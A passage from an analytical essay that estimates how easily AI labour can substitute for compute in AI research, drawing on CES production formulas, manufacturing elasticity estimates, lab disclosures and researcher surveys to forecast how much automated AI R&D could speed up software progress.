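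The index also measures overall model improvement, which comes from extra training compute as well as better software, but estimating ρ requires the pace of software progress alone. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. If software used to provide half of the improvement, a doubling of the overall pace therefore means the pace of software progress roughly tripled. With a tenfold rise in labour, that fits a ρ just below zero instead of −0.8.

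### Compute that grew and work that people still do

Assuming fixed compute causes an even larger error. Experimental compute has been growing about threefold a year, and so has the research effort needed to maintain a steady pace as ideas become harder to find. If effort affects the pace one for one, doubling the pace within a year requires at least six times as much effort, not twice as much. With ten times the labour and three times the compute, Cobb–Douglas gives only 5.5 times as much effort. Reaching six would take a ρ of about 0.5, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. So a tenfold rise in labour that doubles the pace can imply a σ of either 0.56 or 2, depending on whether compute and the required effort are assumed to stay fixed or to triple.

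α matters as well. If compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, Cobb–Douglas predicts only a 2.2-fold speed-up from a tenfold rise in labour, even with compute fixed. A speed-up of two would then imply a ρ of −0.13 instead of −0.8.

Some of the extra labour also uses chips that could have run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent now. If it is now large, an estimate of ρ based on OpenAI's total research compute would be wrong, because less of that compute is left for experiments.

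Finally, AI has automated only part of the work. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic's staff would get through only 1.35 times as much work. Mint reports that AI at least collaborates closely on more than 90 per cent of the work. If collaboration also doubled the speed of the 64 per cent between those two figures, staff would get through 2.4 times as much. Effective labour may therefore have grown much less than the number of agents or the amount of code.

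There is direct evidence that waiting for people slows the agents down. Anthropic says human review of code has become a bottleneck, and Anthropic's agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. A modest speed-up could therefore reflect a shortage of human attention rather than a shortage of compute. Further automation might remove the first shortage but would not remove the second. The two-input CES formula can't distinguish between these explanations.

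Spending data could provide another test. AI has made cognitive labour much cheaper, so if σ is below one, the share of research spending that goes to labour, including AI systems that do people's work, should have fallen. Rai reports that the list-price value of Claude's internal use overtook Anthropic's monthly personnel costs, excluding stock-based pay, in April 2026. Spending on cognitive labour has clearly risen, but whether its share rose depends on how fast spending on experiments grew. List prices also exceed Anthropic's cost of running the model.

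METR probably saw some of the missing data. According to The Indian Express, it found no sign of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further progress. This is mild evidence against a very low σ. But Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

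Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster, and said that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis. The same concern could apply to a good estimate of ρ, since competitors could use it to decide whether to spend additional money on researchers or chips.

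## How software research differs from a factory

Laboratory records don't yet give a usable ρ for AI research, so the manufacturing estimates remain the most careful measurements available. How well they apply to AI research depends on how research differs from manufacturing. Some differences change ρ. Others leave ρ unchanged but change how much labour or compute should be entered in the formula, which can matter more, and a few only make every estimate less certain.

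### Chips that do more each year

AI research comes close to improving its own equipment, because better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, whereas a factory doesn't improve its presses by making more washing machines. For this reason, Davidson treats the number of experiments, rather than compute, as the real input in his Forethought note.

More efficient algorithms don't affect ρ, but they can change a forecast a great deal. With ρ at −0.4 and α at 0.5, a thousandfold rise in cognitive labour makes progress 4.9 times as fast if the number of experiments stays fixed. If algorithms also become ten times as efficient, so that the chips run ten times as many experiments, progress is 39 times as fast. The ceiling on the speedup rises from 5.7 to 57, and keeps rising for as long as algorithms improve.

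### Whether small experiments predict large ones

The extra experiments help only if researchers can learn from them. Better algorithms add no useful experiments if the smallest informative experiment has to grow with the largest training run. Whitfill and Wu assume that it is a constant fraction of the largest run. But AIs doing the research might be better than people at extrapolating from small runs. If they could learn as much from runs a tenth of the size, the laboratory could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips.

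In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) thinks most important software innovations take a lot of compute to discover and are useless in small models, though he describes his arguments against a software explosion as "not very strong".

Some experimental evidence supports his view. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where this gain came from. They changed one component of a small modern model at a time, such as the optimiser or the way it represents word order, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to perform equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes they tested made only a 7.9-fold difference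 together, although multiplying their separate effects would predict 21.7-fold.

By contrast, the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, grew with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at a range of small sizes. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If these trends continue up to the scale of 2023, the Transformer's advantage reaches 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies efficiency by another 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of this gain comes from the Transformer and the better balance, both of which help more in larger runs.

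Small experiments therefore gained much less from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate an improvement of only about 20-fold for runs of 10^16 calculations. Dividing the logarithm of 20 by the logarithm of 3,360 gives a rough value of 0.37 for γ, the previous section's parameter for how strongly better software raises the experimental value of each chip. For experiments a thousandth the size of the 2023 runs, interpolation gives an improvement of about 270-fold and a γ of 0.7. In the earlier example, a γ of 0.7 lowers the total from 1.1 to 0.98, which is below the threshold of 1 for an explosion.

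I would not rely much on the second decimal place. Epoch AI notes that the results depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test improvements in data or anything invented after 2023, and they acknowledge that better tuning might make LSTMs scale better.

Small experiments can still guide researchers, because a laboratory only needs to know whether to adopt an improvement, not exactly how large it will be. The Transformer was already six times as efficient in tiny runs, so nobody needed a frontier-sized run to prefer it. Small experiments mislead researchers when the best choice at a small scale is not the best at a large one.

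In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used small models to work out how to divide compute between model size and training data, but their advice was wrong for large models. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 correction made little difference at the sizes Kaplan had tested, but it accounts for the 3.7-fold gain at the scale of 2023. Using small models was only part of the problem. Later researchers also traced the error to an incomplete parameter count and a poorly chosen training schedule, both of which more careful work could have caught without larger runs.

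Some ideas can't succeed in small models. Epoch AI gives the examples of reasoning training and learning from human feedback, which would probably have been a waste of time on GPT-2. It also cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as describing many innovations that looked good in small runs but not in large ones. It seems reasonable to count small experiments for less than their full value but more than nothing.

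### Testing Davidson's reply

Davidson replied in the Forethought note that near-frontier experiments became scarcer for a decade without slowing progress. This argument is somewhat persuasive even if each leading laboratory could still run as many such experiments as before.

Suppose a leading laboratory's effective cognitive labour rose tenfold over the decade while the number of near-frontier experiments it could run stayed the same. With ρ at −0.4, its research effort rose only 2.4-fold. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they improved 59,000-fold over the decade. In Whitfill and Wu's growth equation, r, the return to software research, would have to be about 12 to sustain that pace with so little extra effort, which is three times the highest central estimate on Tadepalli's list.

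Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken the argument somewhat. By their estimate, algorithms improved just 3,360-fold over eleven years, and part of that improvement required no further research. The Transformer's advantage grew from about 77-fold at 2017 scale to 352-fold at 2023 scale only because training runs got larger. Without that growth, the improvement is about 730-fold and r is about 7, which is still implausibly high.

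So laboratories probably learned a lot from experiments well below the frontier, as Davidson believes. Otherwise, the returns to research must be much higher than published estimates suggest, which is possible because those estimates come from data in which the measured inputs grew quickly. Either way, past progress is evidence against the idea that the need for near-frontier experiments tightly limits research. But some of that progress came from growing training runs, which made old discoveries more valuable. A software intelligence explosion would lack this source of progress because training runs would no longer be growing.

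### Sharing chips and waiting for results

Unlike factory workers, AI systems that do research run on chips that could run experiments instead. Tadepalli leaves the division of chips between these two uses to future research, but the CES formula gives a rough idea of how much sharing them reduces research output.

Suppose a laboratory's chips could supply 1,000 times today's cognitive labour if they ran only AI workers. Under Cobb–Douglas with α at 0.5, the best choice is to give half the chips to the workers and keep half for experiments. Progress is then 16 times as fast as today, compared with 32 times if the thousandfold labour needed no chips. At ρ = −0.4, the workers should get only 12 per cent of the chips, and progress is 3.6 times as fast as today, compared with 4.9 times if the labour needed no chips. Splitting the chips lowers the speed-up without changing ρ. It lowers the speed-up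 less when experiments are the bottleneck, because the laboratory then has little use for extra workers.

How a laboratory divides its chips between AI workers and experiments could also become a good way to estimate σ. If AI workers needed a tenth as many chips to do the same work, a laboratory with a ρ of −0.4 should cut the share of chips it gives them from 12 to about 7 per cent. With a ρ of zero it should leave the share at half, and with a positive ρ it should raise it. This needs no data on wages or rental prices, because a chip costs the same whichever job it does. It would work only once AI systems did nearly all the research, and the company would have to know how much useful work the systems did per chip.

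The time experiments take also limits how far researchers can replace compute. Ho and Whitfill remark that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. If a project needs two days of thinking and coding for every five days of waiting, making the thinking and coding instant would shorten the cycle from seven days to five, a speed-up of only 1.4 times.

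A laboratory can cut the waiting by concentrating its chips on one project. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine a team that goes from having a fifth of a company's chips to having all of them. Today the team might work only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If AI systems wrote the code almost instantly, the team could work about 5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this ability to concentrate chips would alone speed up research by 1.5 to 3 times.

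Each training step builds on the last, and beyond some point extra chips don't make a step any faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that past algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting shorter. This is reasonable for models of a fixed capability, but laboratories have mostly used the savings to train more capable models, so we have little evidence of how fast waiting times could shrink. Waiting time is effectively a third input, and estimates of σ for capital and labour don't account for it.

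### Smarter workers

The manufacturing estimates describe what happens when a plant has more or fewer workers of a given skill. In a software intelligence explosion, the workers would also become smarter and faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who were current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, compared with everyone being as good as the median. Eight people answered, and their median guess was 6.25-fold. Since companies already employ people of mixed ability, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that raising today's staff to the level of the best would give a gain of about 2.5-fold, with a 90 per cent range from 1.25 to 5.

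The eight friends knew the work but are not a representative sample. Their median was above the 4-fold that Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected. Their answers also don't settle ρ, because nobody knows how much effective labour the best researchers supply. If α is 0.5, a 2.5-fold gain takes 6.25 times as much effective labour when ρ is zero and about 11 times as much when ρ is −0.4.

The survey attributed a 3.25-fold difference to choosing better experiments. Someone who chooses well learns more from the same chips, so it makes sense to count this skill as extra compute. If moving from today's staff to the best researchers captures half of that difference on a logarithmic scale, the effect is the same as having 1.8 times as many chips. The ceiling implied by a σ of 0.7 then rises from 5 to 9.

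Davidson suggests raising ρ to allow for smarter workers. Counting their better judgement as extra compute seems better, because good judgement would remain valuable even after the laboratory had more workers than it could use. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe AI systems could eventually choose experiments so well that progress would be at least 1,000 times faster than with the best human judgement. If they are right, the factory ceiling would hardly matter. But their main reason is that they see no sharply diminishing returns among top researchers, which is weak evidence about judgement so far above human ability.

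It is also unclear how to convert intelligence into a quantity of labour. Tadepalli points out that if labour is a single quantity, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ho and Whitfill make a similar point about infinite copies of GPT-2, and note that there is very little data on whether making researchers twice as smart is as good as having twice as many. Smarter workers should speed up progress, but nobody can estimate well by how much.

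### Faster workers and what researchers expect

A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast can do the work of 30 people without the coordination that 30 people would need. But the chips don't speed up, so each hour of thinking comes with a thirtieth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would cut progress per hour of thinking to 22 per cent of its usual level, for an overall gain of about 7-fold. They think that having 30 times as many of these faster researchers would then only triple progress. Both changes increase labour 30-fold in the CES formula, but in practice speed helps more because it avoids duplicated work.

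The 22 per cent rests partly on informal polls, which also provide some direct evidence about ρ. In one poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with different amounts of compute. Their median answers were 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of it. The CES formula fits both answers with a ρ of about −0.58, or a σ of 0.63, which is within Oberfield and Raval's range for manufacturing. However, the fit also gives an α of only 0.12, because these researchers depend little on compute. The resulting ceiling is 38, whereas the same ρ with an α of 0.5 would give 3.3.

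The match with manufacturing is fragile. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median estimate of the gain from ten times the compute was between 1.2- and 2-fold, towards the top of that range. If we replace the 1.18-fold gain with 1.5-fold and keep the other answer, ρ moves to about −0.1.

Another survey, in March 2024, asked five current or former employees of frontier AI companies how much faster AI would progress if their company had 30 AI copies of each person, all working 30 times as fast. The answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double the mean to get the speed-up in software alone. A tenfold speed-up from 900 times the labour corresponds to a ρ of −0.2 with α at 0.5, but the individual answers imply anything from well below −0.4 to above zero. The answers are guesses about conditions that nobody has worked in,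 but unlike factory data, they concern researchers and compute.

### Beyond the observed range

Davidson writes in the Forethought note that estimates of ρ often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. In some studies the range is even narrower, such as Raval's, where the plotted ratio varied by only about 20 per cent. A thousandfold rise in labour is roughly ten doublings, compared with about one in the settings Davidson describes.

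Even perfect data on AI research for every level of labour up to ten times today's would not determine the ceiling. If σ were 0.7 throughout that range and α were 0.5, progress at the end of the range would be 2.4 times as fast as today. The table shows how the ceiling would depend on ρ at higher levels of labour.

| ρ beyond a tenfold rise in labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| −1 | 3.3 |
| −0.43 (unchanged) | 5.0 |
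| −0.1 | 57 |
| 0 | none |

All four possibilities fit the data perfectly. ρ might rise because abundant labour makes it worthwhile to develop methods that use very little compute. It might fall if researchers run out of ways to improve an experiment and have to wait for its result. Extrapolation therefore widens the range of possible ceilings in both directions.

AI research so far may not have gone far beyond the factory range. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI makes AI research labour 1.7 times as productive, a much smaller gain than Anthropic's staff have reported. That gain is too small to estimate ρ from, because with compute fixed and α at 0.5, it would speed up progress by 30 per cent if ρ were zero and 26 per cent if ρ were −1.

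### Changing how research works

Davidson expects fast AI researchers to reorganise their work quickly, which would bring ρ closer to the long-run value of zero in Jones's hypothesis. Laboratories also have an advantage over factories that doesn't depend on how fast the researchers think. A factory has to replace a large press before it can use ten small ones, whereas a laboratory can run one large experiment today and a thousand small ones tomorrow on the same chips.

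Fast reorganisation is a good reason to ignore short-run estimates of σ, but a much weaker reason to assume that ρ is zero. It only gets a laboratory to its long-run σ sooner, and in factories even the long-run estimates are mostly low. To get from there to a ρ near zero, a laboratory would have to find and test new research methods that use far less compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical month in which each team does one small training run a week. At that rate, 50 rounds of testing would take about a year, unless the laboratory gave the team more chips.

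Laboratories can also move effort towards research that needs less compute. Davidson mentions better scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks) and a cycle in which AI systems generate data to train their successors.

Oberfield and Raval's formula for reallocation between plants gives an idea of how much this could raise σ. Suppose that a laboratory divides its budget equally between projects that spend 80 per cent of their money on compute and projects that spend 20 per cent, which makes χ 0.36. Let σ be 0.4 within each project. If progress in one kind of project can easily replace progress in the other, with an elasticity of 2, then σ for the whole laboratory is

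0.64 × 0.4 + 0.36 × 2 = 0.98

If better models need progress in both, with an elasticity of 0.5, the result is only 0.44.

Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. That suggests some routes to progress don't depend on ever larger training runs, but some of these still rely on large runs indirectly. DistilBERT, an early model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute, but someone had to train BERT first. Other routes need compute at a different stage. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times the training compute, but they also need much more compute to run. Moving effort between projects probably raises ρ for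 a laboratory as a whole, though perhaps not all the way to zero.

### When prices mislead

Economists infer σ from prices by assuming that firms can buy as much of each input as they want at the market price. This assumption fits most factories fairly well but fits AI companies poorly. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the market for AI chips isn't competitive, because Nvidia has such a large share of it.

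If chips are rationed, an extra chip is worth more to a company than its price, so the company's spending understates the importance of compute. The reported figures for OpenAI in 2024 give an α of 0.59, but if an extra chip was worth twice its price, the correct α is 0.74. At ρ = −0.4, that lowers the ceiling from 3.8 to 2.1. Rationing can also distort estimates of σ. If shortages worsened as compute became cheaper, companies bought less of it than they wanted, and estimates from those years are too low.

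Pay in company shares has the opposite effects. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is 40 per cent of total pay. If that is right, and the $700 million that OpenAI reportedly spent on salaries leaves out the rest, labour cost about $1.75 billion, α is 0.36, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 is 12.5. If shares also became a larger part of pay over time, researchers' total pay rose faster than their measured pay, which would make estimates of σ too high.

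Rationing and share-based pay make ρ harder to measure in a laboratory than in a factory, though they don't change ρ itself. They also leave α so uncertain that the ceiling could vary several-fold.

The table shows what each feature changes. The last column compares progress on a fixed stock of chips with a forecast that uses the manufacturing estimate of ρ without adjustment.

| Feature of AI research | What it changes | Effect on the forecast |
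|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments | Compute input | Faster |
| Small experiments predict large ones only partly | Compute input | Slower |
| AI workers and experiments share the same chips | Both inputs | Slower |
| Long runs take time that labour cannot remove | Adds a third input | Slower |
| Smarter workers choose better experiments | Both inputs; widens uncertainty | Faster |
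| Faster workers avoid duplicated effort | Labour input | Faster |
| Labour rises far beyond the observed range | Uncertainty only | Either way |
| Laboratories reorganise quickly | ρ, towards its long-run value | Faster |
| Effort moves to research that needs less compute | ρ, probably upwards | Faster |
| Companies cannot buy all the chips they want | Uncertainty: estimates of α, and possibly of σ, are too low | Either way |
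| Researchers receive much of their pay in shares | Uncertainty: estimates of α, and possibly of σ, are too high | Either way |
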